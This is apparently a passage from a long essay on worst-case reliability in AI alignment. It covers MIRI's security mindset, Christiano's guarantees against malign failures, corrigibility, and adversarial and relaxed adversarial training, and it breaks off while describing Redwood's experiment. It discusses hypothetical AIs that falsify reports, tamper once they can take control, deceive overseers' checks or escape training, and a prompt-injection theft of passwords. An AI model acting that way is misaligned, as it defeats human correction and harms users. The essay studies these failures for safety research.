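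Rice and Manheim separate four arguments for how results like this would make an actual system safer. The most modest is that the work produces some useful knowledge along the way. The second is that researchers are too confused about agency to align anything, as engineers without calculus or Newtonian physics would be too confused to reach the Moon, and that reducing this confusion would help even without an exact theory. The third requires an exact theory that lets people build at least one advanced system they understand. The fourth requires one that lets them predict the behaviour of any advanced system, including an opaque neural network. This difference matters because a theory that explains only one design is of little use if developers build something else.

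### Security mindset

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue between a computer security professional and a philanthropist, describes the habits of mind he thought such work needed. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset, which he considered harder, means defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

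The dialogue's main example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that a thief will read the file, so the programmer encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. The programmer could then encrypt that key too, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But a thief who can read the whole disk gets all seven at once, so seven keys protect the file little better than one.

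A better solution is for the computer to store a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Security no longer depends on keeping the file secret. A careful designer will still try to keep thieves away from it, in case the hash function has an undiscovered weakness, but only as a second line of defence.

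This attitude also changes how designers treat improbable failures. Some companies used to send customers email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and started receiving misdirected mail, including bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. Yudkowsky thinks a designer should notice that the assumption is false and stop relying on it, rather than ask how likely anyone is to register the domain. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, similarly treat any bug that can crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown how to steal data with it.

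A tail-probability guarantee would let a developer ignore a sufficiently rare crash. Yudkowsky thinks such a crash matters even if it never happens in use, because it shows that the designer does not understand the code. The article *AI safety mindset* on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky used to explain alignment theory, gives the example of a space probe whose software would crash if the planets lined up. NASA would fix the bug without first calculating when the planets would next line up. The article acknowledges that this would be a poor use of effort for an ordinary word processor, whose makers can wait for users to complain.

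The same article compares building bridges with computer security. In logical notation, the two tasks are

bridge: there is a design d such that d stands;

security: there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d survives a.

In Arbital's metaphor, an engineer needs to find one design that works, while a security designer needs one that survives everything an opponent could think of. The security designer cannot be sure of success just because every attack so far has failed. The metaphor is a little unfair to engineers, whose bridges must also survive every load and wind they will meet. But unlike the wind, an opponent deliberately looks for the weakest point in a design.

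The comparison applies even if the AI system isn't hostile. Anyone who claims that an objective will lead to a certain result is also claiming that every other result scores lower. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress its sensory data would be motivated to do science and make art. Arbital points out that such an AI could score much higher by setting up a device that encrypts a long string of zeros and later reveals the key. The data would look random until the key was revealed, and then compress to almost nothing.

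A critic in the comments, evidently Christiano, accepted this reasoning for a system that maximizes a known objective. He found it more speculative to assume that impressive results from gradient descent might come from a malicious superintelligence with its own goal, and he did not think the article had defended that assumption. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that evolution had done something similar when it selected for reproduction and produced humans who want other things. He added that an advanced system with the wrong goal might pretend to have the right one, which again makes checking it resemble cryptography.

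The critic's other objection was about priorities. Some approaches to alignment seemed almost certain to fail for practical reasons, such as making AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. Others had flaws that worried mainly people with a security mindset. He preferred to fix the practical problems first and become more conservative once he knew which approaches could work at all. He guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. The disagreement is mostly about when to be strict, but it becomes deeper if the strict standard would rule out every approach that the looser one had kept.

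### The omni test and gaps in power

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, or omni test, applies the same reasoning to a system that suddenly becomes all-knowing and all-powerful. If a design would then be unsafe, he wants its makers to treat that as a bug, however unlikely such power may be.

Yudkowsky would be satisfied if a system in this test noticed that something strange had happened, saved its state and stopped. He accepts that perhaps no design could use unlimited power well, and the test does not require it. He also recommends that systems plan from a list of permitted methods instead of a list of forbidden ones. If a system suddenly discovers a thousand new ways to act, a list of forbidden methods probably contains none of them, so the system could use them all. A system restricted to permitted methods would have to wait for people to approve some of the new ones.

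A system should therefore not search for ways around its safeguards, even if everyone expects the search to fail. Soares and Fallenstein had similarly wanted agents with no incentive to deceive their programmers, rather than agents that try and fail. Yudkowsky still saw a use for physical barriers, such as a metal cage around the computer to block radio signals. But he wanted designers to plan the system as though every such barrier would fail, and only then add barriers in case the design itself failed.

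Christiano objected in the comments that an AI system may have many parts and the world may contain many AI systems. He asked whether the test required safety even if one part became all-knowing while the others did not. He agreed that this would be a good property, but thought it very ambitious and perhaps unnecessary. He did not expect huge differences in power to arise unnoticed by the AI systems designing new ones. He also thought it possible to say fairly precisely how large a difference a design could tolerate.

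Yudkowsky replied that if a system becomes unsafe when part A gets too far ahead of part B, its designers should have built it to detect this and either limit A or shut down. He asked Christiano what would keep the system safe if this happened. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had only called this case unlikely and had not claimed it was safe.

Both had a point. Christiano's amplification relies on an overseer that stays ahead of the model it trains, so he needed some limit on the gap, and a limit that designers can state and monitor is much better than an unexamined assumption. But Yudkowsky's remedy has a similar weakness. The detector that measures the gap is also part of the system, and if A becomes capable enough, it may outwit the detector as well as B. A design that shuts down when the gap is too large must do so while the detector still works, so it also depends on an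 assumption about how quickly A can improve.

### Dewey's doubts and Soares's answer

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had funded MIRI, tried to decide whether HRAD was worth supporting. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Daniel Dewey (2017) wrote that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it. None of these seemed to capture MIRI's views well, so he used a simple case with three premises instead.

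1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

On this account, the deep understanding that HRAD seeks is supposed to protect against failures nobody has thought of, so HRAD's value does not depend on preventing any particular failure.

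Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, agreed with much of this. He thought existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that nobody should trust an advanced system without a description of it that justified confidence. He doubted that HRAD would provide one. He thought a mature theory of HRAD would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance if they did a reasonable amount.

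His first reason was that he could find no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that needs unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. His remaining hope rested largely on the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, which weakens that hope.

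He also noted that few AI researchers supported HRAD. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisors to review five of MIRI's papers, and tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey gave the most weight to the advisors' opinion. But one commenter observed that all four advisors on the MIRI grant, including Christiano, either had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment methods based on it. Dewey knew that a lack of supporters could be misleading, because he believed MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He did not think it was misleading here, partly because AI researchers had shown much more interest in MIRI's other topics.

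Finally, he thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps, each of which people would endorse. He quoted Christiano's view that a system can have only a rough idea of what people want and still know to ask them and not manipulate them, which would let it correct its remaining errors. If that is right, the third premise is false for many kinds of mistake.

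Nate Soares, co-author of the agenda, replied in the comments. He would restate the third premise as a claim that many mistakes that look small early in design make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. Programs that fail to check the length can write past the end of the space they reserved, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades.

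Soares thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He saw better precedents in the theories of Bayes, Shannon and Turing, which had shown people what tools to use and how to recognise progress. He also gave less weight to unforeseen failures than Dewey had. When Dewey asked which foreseeable failures HRAD addressed, a further reply on MIRI's behalf gave examples, including a system whose objective matches the intended one at low capability but not at high capability. The reply added that individual research problems seldom correspond to individual failures, because understanding AI better should help with many failures at once. This position is coherent, but it makes HRAD's value hard to test before the theory is finished.

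Another commenter suggested that HRAD might play a more modest role by supplying exact requirements for part of an AI system, as temporal logic does for software that runs several processes on the same data. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". It doesn't cover memory use or what appears on the screen, but it makes one difficult part of the design much easier to get right. Dewey found the comparison interesting. He also wanted funders to support enough HRAD research to find out whether he was wrong, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

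### How much risk MIRI would accept

In his reply to Dewey, Soares rejected the idea that high reliability requires mathematical proof that an AI system is perfect, though people sometimes read it that way. He expected any large software system to have plenty of trivial flaws, and he did not think the code of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of thinking, had to be free of bugs or proven safe to be worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work. If a safety-conscious team failed, he expected it either to get stuck before building an AGI or to clearly see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time.

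This is somewhat at odds with treating every exotic crash as a critical bug. The two positions are compatible if a crash is a reason to investigate the design but some trivial flaws can be left in the running system. However, it is difficult to know which flaws are trivial, and the makers of C evidently could not tell.

Cryptographers don't insist on absolute proof either. Arbital notes that the widely used RSA cipher depends on the prime factors of very large numbers being hard for ordinary computers to find, which nobody has proved. There are mathematical reasons to believe it, and such reasons have sometimes been reliable, whereas purely verbal arguments for a cipher's strength mostly have not.

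A valid proof can also fail to guarantee security because it leaves out something an attacker can use. Arbital gives the example of a machine that guards a 20-character password. A valid proof shows that the machine answers only "Yep" or "Nope", but it doesn't cover how long the machine takes to answer. If the machine compares characters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who times the answers can therefore find the letters one by one, testing at most 26 candidates for each, or 520 in all, instead of searching about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters. Even if each candidate needs a million repetitions to average out random delays, the attack takes at most 520 million guesses.

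Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expected AI to kill everyone, that he was not asking for provable alignment or for certainty. He would accept a chance of just under 50% that a powerful AGI killed more than a billion people, if it could carry out an enormous engineering task that would stop others from building a dangerous AGI. In the notation used earlier, τ is a billion deaths and δ is one half, and both apply to the whole undertaking rather than to each action. He thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting below near-certain extinction, and that anyone who managed this could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort.

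That figure reflects how bad he thought the alternatives were by 2022, after MIRI had changed its strategy, not a target from the original agenda. But Soares had already denied wanting proof five years earlier, so the denial was not simply a retreat. Yudkowsky also thought the problem could be solved in principle. He guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turn out to work, could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

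Yudkowsky could tolerate so much risk and still want such deep understanding because he was worried about errors that affect the whole design, not occasional bad outputs. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that becoming much more intelligent is itself a distribution shift, because it gives the system new options. Problems may appear only then, or return after earlier corrections seemed to remove them. A system with such an error may be almost certain to fail once it is much more intelligent, however rarely it failed before. A failure rate of one in a billion for a weak system would therefore be little evidence of whether a stronger one had a 5% or a 95% chance of causing a disaster.

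MIRI's standard was that designers should understand a system well enough to have good reason to expect that it will stay safe, or stop safely, at every level of capability it might reach. The standard set no bound on the loss for each input, so a design could meet it and still make mistakes, even serious ones, if they did not lead to catastrophe. A design could also fall short without ever having made a mistake, if it behaved well only because it was weak. A developer can estimate a failure rate by counting failures, but there is no similar way to measure whether people understand a design well enough. The omni test can expose a bad design, but it is a thought experiment, and the people who answer it may misunderstand the system in the same way as its builders.

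## What Christiano means by a worst-case guarantee

Christiano's standard was about how a trained model behaves, unlike MIRI's, which was about how well people understand a design. In 2018 he described the goal as a model that never, on any input, gives an output its overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons prosaic AI alignment might turn out to be impossible.

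The target is still narrower than good performance on every input. In a later revision, Christiano wanted high reward on average together with behaviour that is always "acceptable". In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger, whom Christiano advised on this research, gives two conditions for a definition of "acceptable". First, people should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour on every input should not make a hard problem much harder. A definition that permitted deception would fail the first condition, and one that demanded a correct answer to every question would fail the second.

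Hubinger counts both honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting as acceptable. A model that did nothing would therefore be acceptable, but its average reward would be too low. Developers could add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss, but Hubinger points out that this alone gives only an average-case guarantee.

### Malign and benign failures

Christiano contrasts malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal, with benign failures, in which it performs poorly because it can't handle a new situation.

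Christiano gave an example of the malign kind in an interview with AXRP (2021). Suppose an AI manages a company's warehouses. Reports on how well deliveries went are sent to a data centre, where developers may use them months later for training. If the AI cares about the numbers in those reports and not about deliveries, it has a reason to falsify them. The first time it does, people correct the reports and add the tampering to the training data with a bad score. The AI might then learn to leave the reports alone and concentrate on deliveries, or it might learn to tamper only when it can stop people from ever recording another bad score. Both lessons fit the training data, but the second produces a system that runs warehouses well until it can take permanent control of the reports.

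Hubinger calls this capability generalization without objective generalization. The model's skill at finding effective actions carries over to new situations, but the objective it had in training does not.

The same system might fail benignly by sending every truck to the wrong depot when a flood closes the roads. This could be expensive, but such mistakes would not consistently give the AI more control. Christiano compares benign failures to weaknesses in physical or computer security, which create opportunities for destructive conflict but do not systematically work against human values. He thinks malign failures do systematically work against human values, and that they threaten humanity even without any other dangerous technology.

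Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Chess shows why it may be impossible. A program that never made a mistake in any position would have to play perfectly, which no computer can yet do. But it is easy to write a program that never alters the record of the game to give itself an extra queen, because no position, however hard, forces it to cheat. Similarly, an AI system that doesn't know what to do can often stop or ask for help, whereas to fail malignly it has to do something harmful competently.

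It is plausible that some policies never fail malignly, since a system that does nothing never fails in that way. This doesn't show that training can find a policy that is both useful and free of malign failures. Christiano thought malign failures were less likely than benign ones and might be avoidable even in the worst case, but he had no proof.

### The formal version

Christiano wrote a formal version of the goal in 2016, before he limited it to malign failures. His example of a catastrophe in *Learning with catastrophes* is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A car could do this by mistake as easily as on purpose, so the 2016 definition covers some failures he would later call benign.

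Let Π be a class of policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. Let h be the transcript of an episode, and let C(h) be 1 if the oracle calls h catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The safe policies are

Π_safe = every π in Π such that C(h) = 0 for all transcripts h that π could produce, whatever the environment does.

A conventional learner tries to earn about as much reward as the best policy in Π. Christiano's learner only has to match the best policy in Π_safe, but over its T episodes it must also keep this probability very small:

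P(C(h) = 1 in at least one episode).

Suppose Π contains three policies for a delivery car. The first earns 0.95 per episode but speeds past a school if a certain road sign is missing. The second is cautious, earning 0.90 per episode and never doing anything catastrophic. The third leaves the car in the garage and earns nothing. Over 1,000 episodes the first policy could earn 950, but the benchmark is the cautious policy's 900. A learner that earned 880 without a catastrophe would fall only 20 short of the benchmark. A learner that sped past the school even once would fail, however much it earned.

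In principle, unlimited access to the oracle turns this into an ordinary learning problem. Before each real episode, the developer runs the learner in every possible environment. If a run produces a catastrophic transcript, the developer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. A competent learner eventually gets through the search without a catastrophe, because the search finds at most as many catastrophes as the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus one per episode.

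There are too many possible environments to check every one. An episode with just 100 yes-or-no observations has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Christiano suggested adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to avoid this exhaustive search.

He also described a batch version, in which the learner first receives many training episodes and only catastrophes after training count. This version makes sense only if training cannot do lasting harm. *Online Learning 2*, another formal treatment of catastrophes, relies on a similar separation between training and use, which would fail if an AI could escape its training simulation. Its method also needs a hypothesis about where the catastrophes lie that contains some truth for every candidate rule on every example. Such a hypothesis may be very difficult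 to find.

### What the oracle has to know

The oracle must be able to judge any sequence of observations and actions, including sequences that have never happened. This lets training begin before the system has any contact with the real world, so the car can learn to avoid hitting people without first hitting someone.

The oracle also has to decide whether the agent should have been able to handle what it saw. Suppose someone shows a medical AI forged records in which every doctor and test result agree that a poison is a cure. If the oracle counts recommending the poison as a failure, perhaps no useful policy will count as safe. But if it excuses every mistake that began with a forgery, the guarantee offers no protection against forgers.

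A human reviewer may be a good enough oracle for a weak system. But a powerful system might send an innocent-looking email that asks an outside attacker for help. Christiano concluded that the oracle should generally be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. The team would also need to solve what he called the informed oversight problem, which is roughly how an overseer can learn enough of what a system knows to judge its actions.

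The 2018 version requires even more of the overseer, which has to recognise when an input and output together amount to a malign failure. The same command to delete a backup could come from a confused system or from one preparing to resist correction, so the overseer would need evidence about why the system chose it. The overseer could instead reject every output that looks catastrophic, whatever the reason. But the guarantee would then cover benign failures too, and Christiano's optimism depended on excluding them.

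The guarantee also depends on the overseer's judgment, because a model could meet the target and still cause harm that the overseer failed to recognise. ARC later wanted a mathematically well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that would score how good a model's outputs are. Such a function would make the target precise, but its designers would still have to choose the right function.

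### Three cases near the line

Christiano described a case in which the distinction does not hold. A system predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If a household robot's prediction gave slightly too much weight to tidiness and slightly too little to having its owner at home, the best plan according to that prediction might be to lock the owner out. The robot's error would be ordinary ignorance, but by searching for the best plan it would competently pursue the wrong goal. Christiano conceded that incompetence does systematically work against human values in such a design, so whether an error is benign depends partly on how the system uses the mistaken prediction.

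Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and gets a capable assistant to steal its user's passwords. This fits the literal definition of a malign failure, because the assistant remains competent and serves a goal its makers did not intend. But Christiano allows that benign failures may serve an external attacker, apparently because such failures help whoever happens to attack and do not consistently favour the goals that AI systems tend to adopt. This reasoning would be less convincing if most attackers were AI systems with similar goals.

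The hardest case for the guarantee may be an honest mistake that nobody can undo. Suppose an AI that controls a dam relies on a broken sensor, opens the gates and floods a town. This failure is benign by Christiano's definition. He accepted that benign failures could threaten human survival in high-stakes situations, as human incompetence can.

A guarantee against malign failures alone therefore doesn't fully solve the problem of permanent failure. Developers would still have to make the system competent enough that such errors are very rare, or limit the damage any one decision can do. Hubinger's version has the same gap, because if honest mistakes are acceptable, a model could always behave acceptably, earn a high average reward and still flood the town. People could be happy with it only if something else protected them from such errors.

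### Never intending harm and never causing it

Christiano hoped to draw a sharper line by aiming for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour. He used "corrigible" to mean, roughly, helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. In 2018 he called this hope highly speculative, but he explained how the approach might work in a discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai.

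If the household robot asks which behaviour is best according to its estimate of the owner's values, it treats the estimate as final. It then has a reason to hide its plan, because an owner who discovered the plan would correct the robot and lower the score it is trying to maximize. Christiano preferred that the robot ask what it should do, given its best guess about the owner's values. It then has a reason to learn more before acting, and it recognizes that the owner can tell it the guess is wrong. If its plan came to include stopping a "meddlesome human" from interfering, it should notice that this step is bad. Such a robot could make the same error about tidiness and might still tidy too much, but it would not lock the owner out to avoid complaints.

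Wei Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and hacks into its user's bank undetectably, not knowing that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano replied that this was a competence failure, not incorrigible behaviour. It would have been incorrigible if the AI had avoided detection because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it had cut back its usual ways of informing people. He called these failures of commission and thought it much more plausible that they could be avoided. The same theft, carried out in the same way, could therefore violate the guarantee in one system but not in another.

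Another commenter proposed calling the two standards "intent corrigibility" and "consequence corrigibility". A system has the first if it never deliberately tries to produce bad outcomes, and the second if it is competent enough that its actions have results people would call corrigible. The commenter thought that no reasoner with limited abilities could guarantee the second in the worst case, and that Christiano's approach required a worst-case guarantee only for the first.

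Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also defines corrigibility by what a system has reason to do, calling a goal corrigible if it does not incentivize avoiding shutdown or proper updates to the goal. An AI that accidentally cut its own shutdown cable could still have a corrigible goal, even though nobody could then shut it down.

Christiano was willing to accept this weaker standard because people should be able to correct a corrigible system's mistakes. He hoped that such a system, if also competent enough, would be in a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which repeated correction leads towards good outcomes. He did not think hacking a bank was nearly severe enough to push a system out of the basin. He still wanted to determine whether the basin exists, and Yudkowsky doubted that training could reliably produce corrigibility.

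### Where a smarter overseer would come from

Christiano thought AI safety researchers had been extremely pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers. He considered his techniques much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model. He hoped amplification would provide such an overseer, with Amp(M), the amplified version of M, judging M's outputs during training.

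But amplification needs more than good average behaviour, because each newly trained model becomes part of the next overseer. If the new model has acquired a rare malign behaviour, the current overseer has to notice it. An overseer that is reliable only on average could miss it, and the next overseer would then contain it.

Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He notes that the guarantee has to hold only for models that training could produce along the way. Developers could, for example, use an earlier version that they trust to oversee a later one, as long as the gap between them is small enough for the earlier version to understand and check the later one. Having aligned agents inside the overseer does not ensure that the overseer is aligned, since Christiano accepted that a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned.

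Making the overseer safe may also conflict with making it smart. Christiano proposed dividing tasks into small pieces, partly so that nobody had to read a large input that might manipulate them. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai compares this to translation. A translator who sees only small pieces of a sentence cannot use everything they know about the language, and may not notice that the sentence is ambiguous. Wei Dai argues that people's sense of what it means to be helpful and leave someone else in control depends on similar knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words.

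Christiano thought this was mainly a problem for the system's competence, though he agreed it could also affect corrigibility. The commenter who distinguished intent from consequences thought a highly restricted overseer might be corrigible but incompetent, while one with more information might be competent but not corrigible. They were unsure whether any compromise would be good enough on both counts.

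### A worst case over facts about learning

Christiano's methodology of 2021 applied worst-case reasoning to training methods themselves. Let A be a training method and w a possible set of facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalize. The two standards are then

inputs: for every input x, the trained model M does not fail malignly on x;

learning: for every plausible w, A produces a competitive model that is not egregiously misaligned.

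The first standard applies to one finished model, while the second applies to a training method, which can produce different models depending on w. If the facts about neural networks were favourable, even a crude method might produce a model that met the first standard. The method would still fail the second if someone could describe plausible facts under which it would produce a deceptive model.

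Christiano rejected plain human feedback because he could tell a story in which it failed, and he found such a story for amplification too. Suppose an AI watches many videos and builds a model of the physical world that lets it predict both what cameras will show and what happens off screen, such as which program a computer is running. The search that finds this model is too complex to divide into pieces for AI assistants. Developers could refuse to use the model, but then their AI would not be competitive. If they use it, the AI may again find a plan that stages a scene for the cameras, this time through computers out of view. The overseer has no access to the off-screen facts that would reveal this, so amplification has not supplied an overseer that understands enough to enforce the guarantee over inputs.

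Christiano's next proposal, imitative generalization, searches for models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. As a way the method could fail, he imagined an AI that simulated the world atom by atom and read its data directly off the simulation, without learning how atoms relate to the things people care about. He then realised that this was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself. But the same problem arose if the AI instead used concepts that were merely more basic than human ones, or alien to people, so he went back to improving or replacing the method.

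Christiano admitted that "plausible story" was an imprecise standard. He compared it to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually developed exact definitions of security. He thought working from such stories could be faster than running experiments, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

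Christiano estimated a 25 to 50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that "looks like it works", meaning that nobody involved could think of a plausible story in which it led to egregious misalignment. This was not an estimate of the chance that powerful AI would be aligned or that a particular model would never fail malignly, since the strategy might have a fatal flaw nobody had thought of, and developers might not use it. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof of safety, and he thought experiments could still turn up failures after that.

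He said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that it would have been much lower ten years earlier. He also based it on his experience that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there is none. He thought a failed search would probably identify simple situations in which egregious misalignment seemed inevitable. Separately, he guessed that there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

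## Adversarial training as a route to the guarantee

Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so achieving Christiano's guarantee requires searching for inputs likely to make the model fail. Adversarial training repeats this kind of search as part of a training loop.

1. An adversary, which may be a person, a program or another model, looks for inputs on which the model behaves catastrophically.
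2. The overseer labels what the adversary found and discards false alarms.
3. Developers add the real failures to the training data and retrain the model.
4. The adversary attacks the new model, and the loop continues until the attacks stop working.

If the adversary finds no failures in the last round, the developers have evidence about the set of inputs it could have found, R. The worst-case guarantee concerns a larger set, S, which includes every input the model might receive in use. The developers can extend the result to S only if any model that fails somewhere in S would also fail somewhere in R. Christiano expressed this as a hope rather than an assumption, writing in 2018 that if the adversary finds no failure, "we hope that none exist".

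A round of adversarial testing that finds no failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use either. The 3/n bound applies to tests drawn from a fixed distribution, but an adversary chooses inputs that seem likely to cause failures.

Christiano also foresaw that the loop might settle very slowly or not at all. He thought these problems were much less likely to be fatal than failures an adversary doesn't notice.

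### What a search leaves behind

He illustrated the problem by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The tenth failure then takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years. Finding the first N failures one after another takes 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 seconds, which makes it easy to calculate how many can be found in a given time.

| Search or use over one year | Total seconds | Failures found |
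|---|---|---|
| 1 machine searching | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 23 |
| 1,000 machines searching | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| 1 million machines searching | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 43 |
| 100 million copies in use | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 50 |

The last row assumes that a second of use is as likely to reveal a failure as a second of search. A developer with 1,000 machines would fix the first 33 failures, and the public would discover the next 17. A thousand times as much search finds only ten more failures. To find the fiftieth failure within the year, the developer's 1,000 machines would have to search about 70,000 times as efficiently as ordinary use.

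The doubling is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on how many failures there are. If there were only 20, one machine would find them all in 24 days. This is a reason to care only about malign failures, which may be far fewer than all the mistakes a model can make. But Christiano thought nature would be many times more complex than any training procedure, and could therefore produce many kinds of failure that a search would miss.

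### Making the adversary's job easier

His proposed remedy was to give the adversary advantages that nature lacks. One such advantage is amplification, since a team of people and copies of the model can search more skilfully than one person.

Developers can also let the adversary read the model's internal states. For example, some part of the AI that runs warehouses might become active whenever humans cannot check its delivery reports. The adversary could then try inputs that activate that part and see whether the AI falsifies the reports.

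A more powerful adversary could set some of those states directly. Suppose a pattern of activity inside the warehouse AI stands for "nobody can correct this any more". The adversary could switch the pattern on and see what the AI does, without inventing evidence that would convince the AI. Limiting this power is hard. The adversary should be able to cause any failure that a real situation could cause. But if it can set any state, it can write "falsify the reports" into the last step of the computation, and then every model fails.

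Another option is to widen the definition of failure. The adversary might then succeed by getting the model to think in a way that looks like it could lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. A warehouse AI would fail this test if it worked out how to block a correction and held back only because it was unlikely to succeed, even though it did nothing wrong.

Finally, developers can change the model's inputs to make them easier to fake. An adversary needs convincing footage to fool a model that watches raw video, but it can describe almost any situation to a model that reads a short written summary. However, the model may do its ordinary work less well from a summary.

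### Relaxed adversarial training

Some situations are impossible to construct in advance, however much help the adversary gets. Christiano therefore suggested asking the adversary to describe a kind of situation, which he called a relaxed input, instead of giving a concrete example. Hubinger developed this idea in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where he calls the descriptions pseudo-inputs.

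Christiano set two conditions on relaxed inputs. A model must still be able to avoid unacceptable behavior on all of them fairly easily, and the adversary must be able to easily find one that causes unacceptable behavior if any exists. The adversary may describe "an input that contains X", but not "a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass the second test.

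In Hubinger's first version, the amplified model Amp(M) serves as both adversary and judge. It first proposes a relaxed input α that is particularly likely to make M recommend an unacceptable action. It then judges whether M is unacceptable on α, and training adds a penalty of 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. As before, "unacceptable" excludes honest mistakes, and the model must also earn a high average reward.

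This version leaves someone to decide which descriptions are fair. Hubinger's second version weights each description by how likely it is to come true. Let α(x) mean that input x fits the description α, let C(M, x) = 1 mean that M behaves unacceptably on x, and let x come from the distribution the model will meet in deployment. Then

P(C(M, x) = 1) ≈ max over α of P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) = 1 given α(x)).

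The penalty is the product on the right, calculated for the α that the adversary proposes. Amp(M) estimates both probabilities. Suppose a fifth of all inputs will carry a date after 2029, and the model behaves unacceptably on one in 1,000 of those. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002. For an absurd description that would corrupt any model, the second factor might be 1, but the first would be close to zero. The penalty would then also be close to zero, so no rule against such descriptions is needed.

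The right-hand side never exceeds the true probability, but it can be far below it. If a model had 1,000 unrelated triggers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the total risk would be about one in 1,000, but the worst single trigger would contribute only one in a million. The estimate is good only if the adversary finds a description that covers nearly all the failures at once. The formula also changes the goal to a tail-probability guarantee, because a small enough penalty means a low estimated probability of unacceptable behaviour, even though the adversary searches for worst cases.

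Hubinger lists three conditions that must hold for the penalty to work. First, when Amp(M) estimates that the risk is below some level, it must be right. Second, when the risk is above that level, there must be some description that would convince Amp(M), and the adversary, a role that Amp(M) also plays, must be able to find it fairly easily. Third, training must be able to find a model that satisfies the overseer. None of these follows from the formula, and he thought the second depended heavily on how well the overseer's tools for looking inside M resist deception.

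A reader objected that training against such a penalty might produce a model that only looks acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model may overfit to the check but is not trying to fool it, and he thought developers could solve overfitting. He hoped to enforce an easily checked property that rules out deception. This reply assumes that the check runs early and often enough, and a penalty applied after deception has begun could make matters worse.

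### Redwood's test on injuries in stories

Redwood Research tried ordinary adversarial training, with concrete inputs, on a task that Christiano had proposed (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). The goal was a system that would read three sentences of a story and add a fourth without introducing an injury. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier, a second model with 304 million parameters, rejected any that it flagged as introducing an injury. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, so an injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophic failure.

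They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction. Then they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

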